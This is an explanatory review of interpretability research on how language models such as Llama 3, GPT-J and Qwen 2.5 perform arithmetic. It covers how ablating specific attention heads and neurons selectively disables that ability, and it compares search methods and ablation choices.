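# Disabling arithmetic in language models by ablating attention heads and neurons

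## How a language model does a sum, and what it means to disable that

Large language models learn to do sums while learning to predict text. Since about 2023, researchers have traced which internal parts of a model take part when it adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides. Some have also switched those parts off, which is called ablation, and measured what the model can no longer do. If an ablation stopped a model from adding and left its other abilities intact, that would suggest that arithmetic depends on a separable set of parts. It would also be a small example of removing one ability from a trained model, which people want to do with more harmful skills.

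### From "3 + 5 =" to "8"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, numbers, punctuation) and output a score for every token that could come next. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta used in many of these experiments, has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999, as Levy and Geva (2025) note in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. So "3 + 5 =" is four tokens, and the answer is one. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it needs two steps to write 12.

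The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, the list has 4,096 entries. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B, and at each layer two kinds of component compute something from it and add the result back in:

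vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. This makes ablation easy, because a researcher can drop one term from the sum and leave the others.

The vector at the "=" position starts with no information about 3 or 5. The model predicts the next token from this position, so information about the operands must reach it, and only attention heads move information between positions. At "=", a head assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, with the weights adding up to one. It takes the weighted average of what it extracts from those positions and adds a transformed version to the vector at "=". Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer. L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) tends to attend to the first operand and L15H13 to the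 second. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described these roles in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found the same two heads by a different search in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

Once the operands and the "+" have arrived, the MLP layers combine them. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so it can use only what is already in that position's vector. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the position's vector. Some of those fixed vectors raise the score of "8". To find out when the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the vectors inside Llama 3 8B. The classifiers were accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

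After the final layer, the model compares the vector at "=" with one stored vector per token. This gives every token a logit. The model converts the logits into probabilities and normally outputs the most probable token. Suppose "8" has a logit of 14 and "7" is second with 11, which makes "8" about 20 times as probable. An ablation that lowers the logit for "8" by two leaves the answer unchanged, but one that lowers it by four makes the model output "7". A model with disabled arithmetic can therefore still output a number where the answer belongs, but the wrong number. Counting correct answers also misses any damage too small to change the top token.

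Much of this picture comes from an early study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023). They ran GPT-J and three other models on pairs of questions, copied the output of one attention or MLP layer from one run into the other, and found that attention carries the operands and the operator to the last position, where later MLP layers add information about the result. Their most informative control used pairs with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, the share of the MLP effect that came from late layers at the last position fell from 40% to 4%, while the attention effects stayed in much the same layers.

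The transfer can take as few as two layers. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers. For nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced each position's vector with an average that carried no information about the other numbers. They then let the last position attend to the others only in layers 15 and 16. The cut-down model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C sums that the full model solved, but only 71% of the two-number multiplications. L15H13 and L16H21 are in the same two layers of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, which is some evidence that the different methods are detecting the same thing.

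Once the operands reach the last position, the model still has to compute the result from them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, the operands reach the last position but the model still fails to produce the right result. The two steps are more clearly separated in *Assign and Add* (2026), which examines a small model trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). In that model, the "=" position attends to the operands it needs, and the next MLP layer is critical to adding them.

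### Three tasks that share the name

The sums so far have been bare expressions that the model answers in one step, which Mamidanna and colleagues call mental math. In their tests, Llama 3 8B got 96% of two-number additions right and GPT-J got 56%, while Pythia 6.9B got 13% on multiplication. These differences matter because an ablation can only remove an ability the model has. Stolfo and colleagues put the sums into words ("How much is 3 plus 5?"), but this is still the same kind of task.

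A model that writes out its reasoning produces one token at a time, and later steps can attend to each token. When it reaches "48 / 2 =" and has to fill in 24, the task resembles a bare sum. But the model can also use written steps to avoid a calculation it does badly, for instance by splitting 47 + 38 into 40 + 30 and 7 + 8. Errors also compound over several steps. If each of five calculations is right 90% of the time and a single error spoils the result, the whole answer is right only 59% of the time. Modest damage to single sums can therefore cause a large drop in accuracy on multi-step problems, or no drop if the written steps avoid the damaged calculations.

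To solve a word problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, the model must first work out from the story which numbers matter, which operations to use and in what order. A wrong answer may come from a miscalculation or from choosing the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of subtracting. Bair and colleagues class both GSM8K and a set of bare sums as mathematical reasoning. They also list the bare sums among their multiple-choice tests, in which the model scores options instead of writing the answer. A reported drop in "maths" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these tasks produced it.

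### What an ablation can and cannot show

The procedure in Bair and colleagues is about as plain as ablation gets. They set a head's output to zero, run the test again and subtract:

effect of a head on a task = accuracy of the full model − accuracy without the head

(Some researchers use an average instead of zero, and the next section discusses why this choice matters.) If ablating a head lowers accuracy on sums from 95% to 30%, the head was necessary for those prompts, in that format, with that replacement value and the rest of the model unchanged. If accuracy doesn't change, the head may still contribute to the sum. For example, when two heads both bring the 5 to the last position, removing either one may not affect accuracy.

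Necessary parts need not be sufficient. In preliminary experiments Bair and colleagues kept only the heads that mattered for a task and knocked out most of the others, and the model did badly. A proper test of sufficiency keeps a candidate set of components, a circuit, and ablates everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B. Their score was the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, and from it they computed the circuit's faithfulness:

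faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

It averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This is a strong result for a narrow case, since the test used only four-token sums that the full model already got right. The circuit contained very few heads but most of the MLP layers.

An ablation alone also can't show where a skill is stored. If L16H21's role is to bring the first operand to the last position, then zeroing it means the MLP layers don't receive one of the two numbers, and the sum fails. The weights in those layers that help turn 3 and 5 into 8 are still in place, and would work again if the 3 arrived by another route. Accuracy on sums falls whether the skill is blocked or removed, so telling the two apart takes further experiments.

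### Selectivity and double dissociation

A model may lose the ability to add because an ablation has damaged it in general. Some heads do work that nearly every task needs. Researchers are therefore interested in selectivity, the degree to which an ablation harms the target skill and spares others. Bair and colleagues define a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially hurts the task while barely affecting unrelated ones.

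Imagine a model that scores 95% both on two-digit sums and on questions about capital cities. Researchers switch off one set of heads, A, and test it; then they restore A, switch off another set, B, and test again. With invented numbers:

| | Sums | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| Heads A off | 20% | 92% |
| Heads B off | 93% | 25% |

The top row alone doesn't establish that the ablation is selective, even with 75 points lost on sums and only 3 on capitals, because sums might be more fragile. One wrong digit ruins a sum, whereas "Paris" may stay the top answer through a lot of noise. If so, any damage of about this size could produce the same row. Ablating an equal number of random heads is a simple check on this. The bottom row is a better one, because there the model does much worse on capitals but still does well on sums, which the fragility of sums cannot explain.

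Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and they used the same reasoning on patients with brain injuries long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The pattern is evidence that the two skills depend on at least partly different components. It does not show that set A is used only for arithmetic, since the same heads might also process dates or chess notation, which were not tested in the example.

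### Why arithmetic is a convenient target

A sum has one right answer, and a short script can check it. Wrong answers are also informative. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 additions of seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the correct total is 833, a model of this kind is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834, so its typical mistake is one wrong digit rather than a slightly wrong total.

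Arithmetic also provides a nearly unlimited supply of new problems. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) counts 10 billion distinct questions in five-digit addition alone. Levy and Geva put the number of possible sums of seven two-digit numbers at 10^14, far more than any training data could hold, yet Llama 3 8B still gets about half of such sums right. A model could have memorized small sums, however. There are only a hundred additions of two one-digit numbers, and "3 + 5 = 8" must appear many times in any large body of training text. Even with operands and results up to 1,000, the range Nikankin and colleagues used, there are only about half a million additions.

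Arithmetic is harmless too, so every prompt and answer can be published. Bair and colleagues also ran their search on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where publishing all of them would be questionable.

Removing a procedure such as arithmetic differs from removing a stored fact. "Paris is the capital of France" links one subject to one answer, so asking for it in several wordings can check whether a model has lost it. Addition also applies to inputs that weren't in the model's training data, so the check needs sums of many sizes and formats. A model that had lost the procedure entirely might still answer 2 + 2 correctly because it had memorised the answer.

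Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-J uses different parts of the model for sums and factual questions. For factual questions, the effect of copying activations was concentrated in early MLP layers at the subject of the sentence. The late MLP layers at the last position accounted for only 4% of the effect, compared with 40% for sums. When the task was to repeat a number from the prompt, those late layers accounted for 9%, even though the output was also a number. In layer 19, the 400 most influential neurons for sums and the 400 most influential for facts overlapped no more than two random lists would.

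Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied do arithmetic using a large collection of memorised rules about numbers, something between an algorithm and a look-up table. If they are right, removing addition from such a model means removing many of these rules, each of which covers only some sums.

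## Finding the components and switching them off

To disable arithmetic in a model, researchers have to find which heads to ablate and choose what replaces each head's output. Two searches of the same model can return different lists of heads, and the same head can look more or less important depending on the replacement.

### One head at a time

The simplest search is to ablate each head on its own and retest the model. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, did this with Llama-7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They set one head's weights to zero, tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems covering the four operations, restored the head, and repeated this for all 1,024 heads. The intact model got 74.8% of the problems right. Ablation lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points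 for 976 of the heads, and by ten points or more for only three. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to 2019, when Michel and colleagues ablated the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most of them contributed little.

A single pass like this can miss heads that can substitute for each other, since removing either one may change nothing. Greedy search can find some of these heads. It ablates the head with the largest effect, leaves it off, tests all the others again, and repeats, which reveals substitutes for heads that are already off. If neither head has any effect alone, it can still miss both. Bair and colleagues needed five passes over 1,024 heads, or 5,120 evaluations, to find five heads in Llama 3.1 8B this way.

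Mamidanna and colleagues instead started with all the heads and removed them one at a time. In their cut-down version of Llama 3 8B, information about the operands reaches the last position only in layers 15 and 16, which have 64 heads in total. They removed the head that mattered least, retested the rest, and repeated this until none was left. By my count, this took 2,080 tests. With only five of the 64 heads left, including L15H13 and L16H21, the model still got 95.5% of three-number sums right. Backward removal handles duplicates better because after one of a pair is removed, removing the other does more damage.

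Llama-7B has about 352,000 neurons, 11,008 in each layer, which is too many for these methods. Yu and Ananiadou instead ranked the neurons by calculating how much each one's output raises the log-probability of the predicted answer.

Even setting a head's output to zero is easy to get wrong in code. Each layer of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and multiplies them by a single matrix, which mixes them, before adding the result to the residual stream. Zeroing one head's output before the multiplication removes that head, but zeroing an equally large slice afterwards removes part of what all 12 contribute. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the incorrect version in existing code and compared it with the correct one on a simple copying task. The head effects from the two versions had a correlation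 of 0.06, and their top-five lists had no head in common. Yu and Ananiadou avoid this problem by zeroing the head's weights.

### Path patching

An ablation measures everything that follows from losing a head, including changes in later heads that depend on it. Path patching measures a narrower effect. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, used it on LLaMA2-7B. For addition they generated 10,000 sentences from 36 templates, kept those that the model completed correctly, and paired each with a sentence of the same form that contains no calculation. "42 plus 34 is equal to", for example, goes with "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They then tested each head as follows:

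1. Run both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the "plus" sentence again, but give the head under test the output it had on the "nothing" sentence.
3. Hold all the other heads at their stored outputs from the "plus" sentence.
4. Compare the logit of the correct next token with its original value.

The score for one pair is the relative change in that logit:

effect of the head = (logit after patching − original logit) / original logit

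Zhang and colleagues averaged this over all the pairs. Patching L12H22, one of the strongest heads, gave a score of −14%, meaning that the correct answer's logit fell by 14%. They called a head "key" if its score was below −5%. Fewer than 5% of the heads had a noteworthy effect, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17.

Step 3 distinguishes path patching from ordinary patching. Suppose a head in layer 5 matters only because a head in layer 12 uses its output. Ordinary patching would show an effect for both heads. Path patching holds the layer-12 head fixed, so a change in the layer-5 head can reach the output only through the residual stream and the MLP layers, and the head scores zero. The paper's pseudocode freezes the MLP layers along with everything else, but its appendix lets them respond to the patch. This matters for arithmetic because, if the MLP layers are frozen, the score of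 a head that delivers an operand leaves out its effect on the sum those layers would have computed.

The choice of sentence pairs also determines what the method can detect. Both sentences in the example contain 42 and 34, so a head that copied the 42 identically in both would score zero. L12H22 and L13H11 attend mostly to the operands and still have large effects, so presumably what they copy depends on whether the sentence requires a calculation. Pairs that differ in one of the numbers, like those Stolfo and colleagues used, test more directly whether a head carries an operand.

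Patching a "key" head might not change any of the model's answers. In the earlier example, "8" had a logit of 14 and "7" a logit of 11, so a 14% cut would lower "8" to about 12, which would still be the highest. The percentages also depend on an arbitrary zero point, because adding the same constant to every logit changes them but leaves the probabilities unchanged. I would trust the order of the heads within one model more than the size of their percentages.

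Besides scoring the heads, Zhang and colleagues ablated them cumulatively, replacing each head's output with its average over the "nothing" sentences. Accuracy dropped sharply when they ablated the heads in order from strongest to weakest, but changed by only about 2% when they used a random order.

Path patching also works on units other than whole heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into smaller units and uses path patching to find a family of them specific to arithmetic. Path patching needs a patched run for every unit, so some researchers instead estimate the effects from gradients (edge attribution patching) or train an adjustable gate on each head.

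### Ablating heads in groups

Bair and colleagues reduce the number of runs by ablating many heads at once. They borrow the idea from compressed sensing, a technique in signal processing for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Here the signal is the list of head effects. Each measurement consists of switching off a random group of heads and recording the accuracy on 100 questions. They model the results as

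y = Φx + ε

where y holds the measured results, one per run, and x holds the unknown effects, one per head. Φ is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each run and a column for each head, and a 1 means that the head was off in that run. Anything that a plain sum of head effects can't explain goes into ε.

This relies on two assumptions. The first, sparsity, is that only a few heads matter for the task. The second, additivity, is that the loss from ablating several heads together is roughly the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. Bair and colleagues claim only that additivity is a good enough approximation for the few heads that matter, not that it holds for all heads in the model.

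This example shows how sparsity makes up for missing measurements. A model has four heads, A, B, C and D, and a baseline accuracy of 80.

| Heads off | Accuracy | Equation for the effects |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 50 | A + C = −30 |
| B and D | 70 | B + D = −10 |
| A and B | 40 | A + B = −40 |
| C and D | 80 | C + D = 0 |

There are four equations for four unknowns, but the last one follows from the other three, so they don't fix the answer. For any number t, the following effects fit all four results exactly:

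A = −30 − t, B = −10 + t, C = t, D = −t

With t = 5, for instance, A costs 35 points, B and D cost 5 each, and C is slightly harmful to the model, so that ablating it gains 5. Nothing in the measurements rules this out. Sparsity is the reason to prefer another solution. Add up the sizes of the four effects, ignoring their signs:

|−30 − t| + |−10 + t| + |t| + |−t|

For t between −30 and 10 this equals 40 + 2|t|, and outside that range it exceeds 40 + 2|t|. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, which gives A = −30, B = −10 and C = D = 0, so only heads A and B matter.

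Lasso, a standard form of regression, makes this choice automatically. With M runs and a baseline β₀ that it estimates from the same data, it finds the x that minimises

(1/2M) · ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ · Σ|xⱼ|

The first term penalises a poor fit to the measured accuracies. The second penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Bair and colleagues set λ to 0.01; a much larger value makes every effect zero, leaving none to rank. They then select the five heads with the most negative effects. The search uses only the target task, so it sometimes returns universal heads, whose ablation damages many unrelated tasks. They filter these out afterwards.

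For GSM8K on Llama 3.1 8B they used 100 runs with 2% of the heads off in each. That is about 20 heads per run, and 100 equations for 1,024 unknowns. Purely random groups would leave some heads out more often than others, so the better version of the method balances the groups until every head is off about equally often. In a single comparison on GSM8K, ablating the five heads from each search gave these losses:

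| Search | Evaluations | Points lost on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| One pass over all heads | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Random groups | 200 | 39.5 |
| Balanced random groups | 100 | 48.4 |

The last row somewhat overstates how well the method typically works. Over three random seeds, balanced groups with 100 evaluations produced an average loss of 40.6 points. With 300 evaluations the average loss rose to 52.4 points, close to the result of greedy search with about a seventeenth of the evaluations. For the other skills studied (writing code, swearing and rhyming), the balanced version needed 100 or 200 evaluations on the same model.

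These counts also leave out tuning. Bair and colleagues chose the number of runs and the share of heads to ablate by trying several combinations and keeping the one whose selected heads did the most damage when ablated. Their recommended starting grid has three values for each setting, and trying all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than one pass over every head. The method still saves evaluations for someone who already knows good settings or has a model with many more heads, but a first attempt that includes tuning takes more than 100.

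I worry more about the assumption of additivity. None of the four runs in the example ablates A alone, so the results would be the same if losing A by itself did no harm and the damage came only from losing A together with B or C. One more run, with only A off, would distinguish the two cases. Bair and colleagues partly check the assumption by ablating the selected heads together and confirming that accuracy falls. They also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions between heads as well as single effects. With 500 evaluations on the 96 heads of layers 14 to 16, ProxySPEX found five heads whose ablation lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points. Their own method used 300 evaluations on all 1,024 heads, and ablating the heads it found lowered accuracy by 41.1 points. Modelling the interactions brought little benefit here, although ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the evaluations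 that its developers had used for a search of that size.

### What to put in a head's place

All of these searches replace a head's output with something else, and the choice of replacement matters. The output on a given prompt can be split into the head's average over many prompts and the deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare two kinds of ablation. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, which contains the information about the particular prompt.

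Zeroing a head also removes its average output, which can itself damage the model. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) illustrates this with a point from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Suppose a head adds the value 100 to the residual stream on every prompt. It carries no information, but during training the later layers always received vectors that included the 100. Zeroing the head gives them vectors outside the range they were trained on, so their outputs may become unreliable. If the model then gets sums wrong, the head appears to be needed for arithmetic when it isn't. Mean ablation keeps the 100, so accuracy doesn't change.

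Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of damage "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value itself, which may resemble the output for a different prompt or conflict with everything else in the residual stream. Only deletion reflects how much the component matters. To reduce spoofing, they search for the single constant that does the least damage when it replaces the component on every prompt. No other replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average, so any extra damage from zeroing must be spoofing.

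They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss under their optimal constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. This suggests that most of what zero ablation measures for a typical component is an artefact. However, typical components aren't the important ones, and when a head has little information to delete, almost any measured damage will come from spoofing.

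The heads that Bair and colleagues found behave differently. They ablated the top five GSM8K heads of Llama 3.1 8B both ways, and in a separate test zeroed five random heads. The changes in accuracy, in points with standard deviations, were:

| Ablation | GSM8K | Bare sums |
|---|---|---|
| Top five heads, zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 |
| Top five heads, mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| Five random heads, zero | −6.0 ± 5.8 | +0.9 ± 3.9 |

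Replacing the heads' output with its average instead of zero still causes about nine tenths of the damage. So the model depends on the part of their output that varies from prompt to prompt, as one would expect if the heads carry operands. However, these five heads were selected by zeroing, and a search that used mean ablation from the start might have picked others.

The mean also depends on which prompts go into it. An average over other additions still gives the later layers the information that the prompt is an addition, and removes only the particular numbers. An average over unrelated text removes both. For the early layers of their cut-down model, Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over sums that had the same number at the position being replaced and random numbers elsewhere, which preserved nearly all of the accuracy on A + B + C. Four other replacements, including an average over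 random tokens and the untouched vector from the start of the model, all scored zero. Anyone who had tried only those four would have concluded that the early layers must pass information between the numbers.

Patching replaces a component's output with its output on one specific other prompt. This usually keeps the model closest to its normal range because the two prompts share nearly all their words. It may also remove less for the same reason, since a head's output on "42 nothing 34" can still contain the 42. Patching also requires a well-matched partner for every prompt, which is easy to write for "42 plus 34" and much harder for a GSM8K story. Li and Janson found that mean ablation's ranking of components was much closer to patching's (a rank correlation of 0.83) than zero ablation's was (0.59).

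Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four ways of replacing an ablated component's output in language and vision models, and found that the least damaging one varied with the model and setting. Copying in the output from a random other input usually did the most damage. Circuit extraction switches off everything outside a small set of components at once. For this use, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was too aggressive, and that a circuit needed more components to keep working when the rest were zeroed.

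If the goal is only to disable addition, zeroing a head succeeds when the model can no longer add and its other abilities remain intact, even if part of the damage is spoofing. How much of the damage is spoofing matters when the goal is to explain what the head did.

### Random heads and unstable rankings

The last row of the table above is the control for general damage. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points (± 6) and caused no clear loss on bare sums. So the 60-point loss on sums depends on which five heads are zeroed. GSM8K is a little more sensitive to losing random heads, as one would expect of a multi-step task.

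Random heads come from all over the model, though, while the strongest arithmetic heads are in the middle layers. If heads in those layers were more important for every task, this control would not reveal it. For the copying task in GPT-2 small, Huang therefore compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of five from anywhere in the model and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the top five. Huang measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, because accuracy was already 99.5% and would have hidden smaller effects.

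Ablating one of the top five heads cut that probability by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for random heads from anywhere and 5% for random heads from the same layers. None of the 2,000 control sets matched the top five. Huang then tested whether the same heads mattered more for copying than for simple additions. The evidence that they did was weak in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). Ablating a set of heads can therefore do far more damage than ablating random ones, even when the heads are not clearly specific to the task.

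The lists of heads are also less stable than a phrase like "the top five math heads" suggests. Bair and colleagues took the ranking from one pass over all heads as the reference and counted how many of its top heads their group method recovered, averaged over three seeds:

| Evaluations | Share of top 2 recovered | Share of top 5 | Share of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
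| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

With 100 evaluations, the method recovers fewer than two of the five reference heads on average. Each evaluation switches off 2% of the heads, so each head is off only about twice, both times along with about 20 others, and a weak head can easily look strong by chance.

Bair and colleagues attribute the low recall to the small number of heads that matter. L16H21 and L15H13 together account for a loss of 35 points on GSM8K, and the heads ranked below them have such small effects that their order is mostly noise. The published lists for Llama 3.1 8B support this. Both heads are in the top five in all seven searches, four on GSM8K and three on bare sums, while the other three places vary. Even the greedy search and the single pass share only one other head, L0H28.

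The search can also miss the two strong heads. If all three seeds had returned both at 100 evaluations, recall for the top five would have been at least 0.40. It was 0.33, so at least one search missed a strong head.

Testing heads individually can give a much steadier ranking. Huang ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on two separate halves of the copying prompts, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The model was much smaller and the task much simpler, but the result suggests that much of the instability comes from measuring heads in large groups with few runs. For a model of 8 billion parameters, a quick group search followed by individual tests of the 20 or 30 best candidates would take far less compute than testing every head individually, and would identify most of the heads that made the list by luck.

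## What happens when attention heads are removed

Two studies from 2024 showed that disabling a few attention heads can remove much of a language model's ability to do arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues cumulatively ablated the strongest heads of LLaMA2-7B, accuracy on sums fell by about 70%, while ablating heads in random order had almost no effect.

Removing the heads also reduced accuracy on SVAMP, a benchmark of short word problems, from 34.7% to 11.8%. The model lost about two thirds of its correct answers, a similar proportion to its loss on plain sums. That would make sense if a typical SVAMP problem needs one calculation and the removed heads matter mainly for that step.

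Some of the ablated model's wrong answers look copied from the prompt. In one problem, Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. The intact model starts its answer with a 6, for 65, and the ablated model starts with a 5, the first digit of 53. After "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", the intact model continues with 8 and the ablated model with 3, repeating 1723. Two examples don't establish a pattern. In both, the ablated model still outputs a digit where a digit belongs.

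Zhang and colleagues also trained only the 32 strongest heads, instead of removing them, on problems from four maths benchmarks. The model's GSM8K score rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, slightly more than when they trained the whole model (24.6%). Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, stayed at about 46%, whereas training the whole model lowered it to 40.5%. Training only eight heads raised the GSM8K score to 25.4%. Training these heads is therefore a good way to improve a model's maths, but these results don't establish whether it is better than training 32 random heads, because training fewer parameters tends to disturb other abilities less, whichever parameters they are.

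### One head for addition, another for division

Yu and Ananiadou ablated the heads of the older Llama-7B one at a time and measured each operation separately. These are the accuracies on two-digit problems, in per cent, with each of the three most damaging heads off:

| | Intact | L17H22 off | L15H9 off | L14H19 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 93.2 |
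| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 13.8 |

Without L17H22, the model loses more than half of its additions but very few of its divisions. Without L14H19, it loses nearly three quarters of its divisions but very few additions. Because of this double dissociation, the results can't be explained by one operation simply being more fragile. A single score for "arithmetic" would hide that an ablation can badly damage one operation and leave another almost intact.

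No single head matters much for multiplication. The most damaging ablation in the table lowers the score by 6.1 points. In a separate test on one-digit products, removing L20H18, the head whose loss did the most damage, lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 86.7%. Perhaps several heads do the same work, or each contributes a small part. Results from Llama 3 8B, a newer model, are consistent with this. Nikankin and colleagues needed six heads each for addition, subtraction and division to build circuits that reproduced nearly all of the model's performance. For multiplication they needed 20, and the circuit's faithfulness was still only 0.90.

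The importance of L17H22 for subtraction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the table above, accuracy falls from 94.4% to 72.3%, a loss of 23% of the correct answers. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yu and Ananiadou report a relative loss of 52.6%, but that figure comes from only one of the four wordings they used for each operation. On the other three, the average loss must have been well below 23%. For addition, the two figures nearly agree (56% and 58%).

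Yu and Ananiadou repeated the experiment on GPT-J and describe the results as similar. Ablating L13H9 lowered subtraction accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8%, and ablating L14H14 lowered division accuracy from 51.5% to 34.4%. Addition accuracy, however, was 97% on these prompts with the model intact and stayed between 94% and 98% with any one of the five most damaging heads ablated. Yu and Ananiadou ranked the heads by average accuracy over the four operations, so a head that lowered addition accuracy by much more than 15 points would almost certainly have been among those five. GPT-J apparently has no head like the one Llama-7B depends on for more than half of its additions.

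### Five heads in six models

The broadest evidence now comes from Bair and colleagues, who ablated five heads at a time in six Llama and Qwen models. They chose the heads by their effect on GSM8K and then measured both GSM8K and four general benchmarks. HellaSwag asks how a passage continues, BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a text, ARC Challenge covers school science, and MMLU is the set of exam questions mentioned above. In this table the losses are in percentage points, averaged over three searches, and the fourth column gives the loss on GSM8K as a share of the intact score:

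| Model | Intact GSM8K score | Points lost | Share lost | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 51% | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 50% | 0.7 |

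In every model, ablating the five maths heads eliminates at least half of the correct answers on GSM8K and lowers scores on the general benchmarks by about one point. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating five random heads also lowers the general scores by about one point, so removing the maths heads does no more harm on these multiple-choice tests than removing five random heads.

After the ablation, the models still solve between 10% and 38% of the GSM8K problems. The results don't clearly show that larger models depend more on a few heads, although Bair and colleagues suggest that they do. The 1B Llama model loses the fewest points, but it scored only 32.9 before the ablation, and it loses a larger share of its score than the two larger Llama models do. Among the Qwen models, the largest loses the fewest points. Its score before ablation is also strangely low, well below that of the 3B Qwen model,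 which may have more to do with how the test extracts its answers than with its ability to do maths.

Since a loss on GSM8K needn't come from failed calculations, it helps that Bair and colleagues also ran a search on Llama 3.1 8B that used only bare sums:

| Heads found on | Points lost on GSM8K | Points lost on bare sums |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 60.2 ± 4.3 |
| Bare sums | 37.2 ± 3.2 | 67.2 ± 4.6 |

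The heads in the second row were found by searching on bare sums, with no story. Removing them hurts performance on word problems almost as much as removing the heads found on word problems themselves, and it lowers scores on the general benchmarks by only 0.16 points. This is good evidence that most of the loss on GSM8K in this model comes from failed calculations.

Ablating L16H21 and L15H13 causes most of this damage. In one run, ablating only the first head on the list (apparently L15H13) lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points and left the general benchmark scores unchanged. As Bair and colleagues ablated more heads from the list, the loss on the general benchmarks grew slowly to 1.1 points. A more compute-intensive search with 300 evaluations found heads whose ablation lowered accuracy on bare sums from 85.3% to 13.5%, with a general loss of 1.6 points.

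Llama 3.2 3B shows the same pattern with a different pair of heads. L16H22 and L14H10 rank highest on both the GSM8K list and the bare-sums list. Ablating the five GSM8K heads lowers accuracy on bare sums from 68.3% to 14.7%, a larger relative loss than in the 8B model.

Llama 3.2 1B doesn't follow this pattern. Removing its five GSM8K heads eliminates more than two thirds of its correct answers on word problems, but accuracy on bare sums only falls from 51.7% to 49.7%, which is within the variation between searches. The two searches on this model found no heads in common. The GSM8K score alone would suggest that these are arithmetic heads, but the model doesn't need them to add numbers. They might help it follow the story or write out its steps in the expected form.

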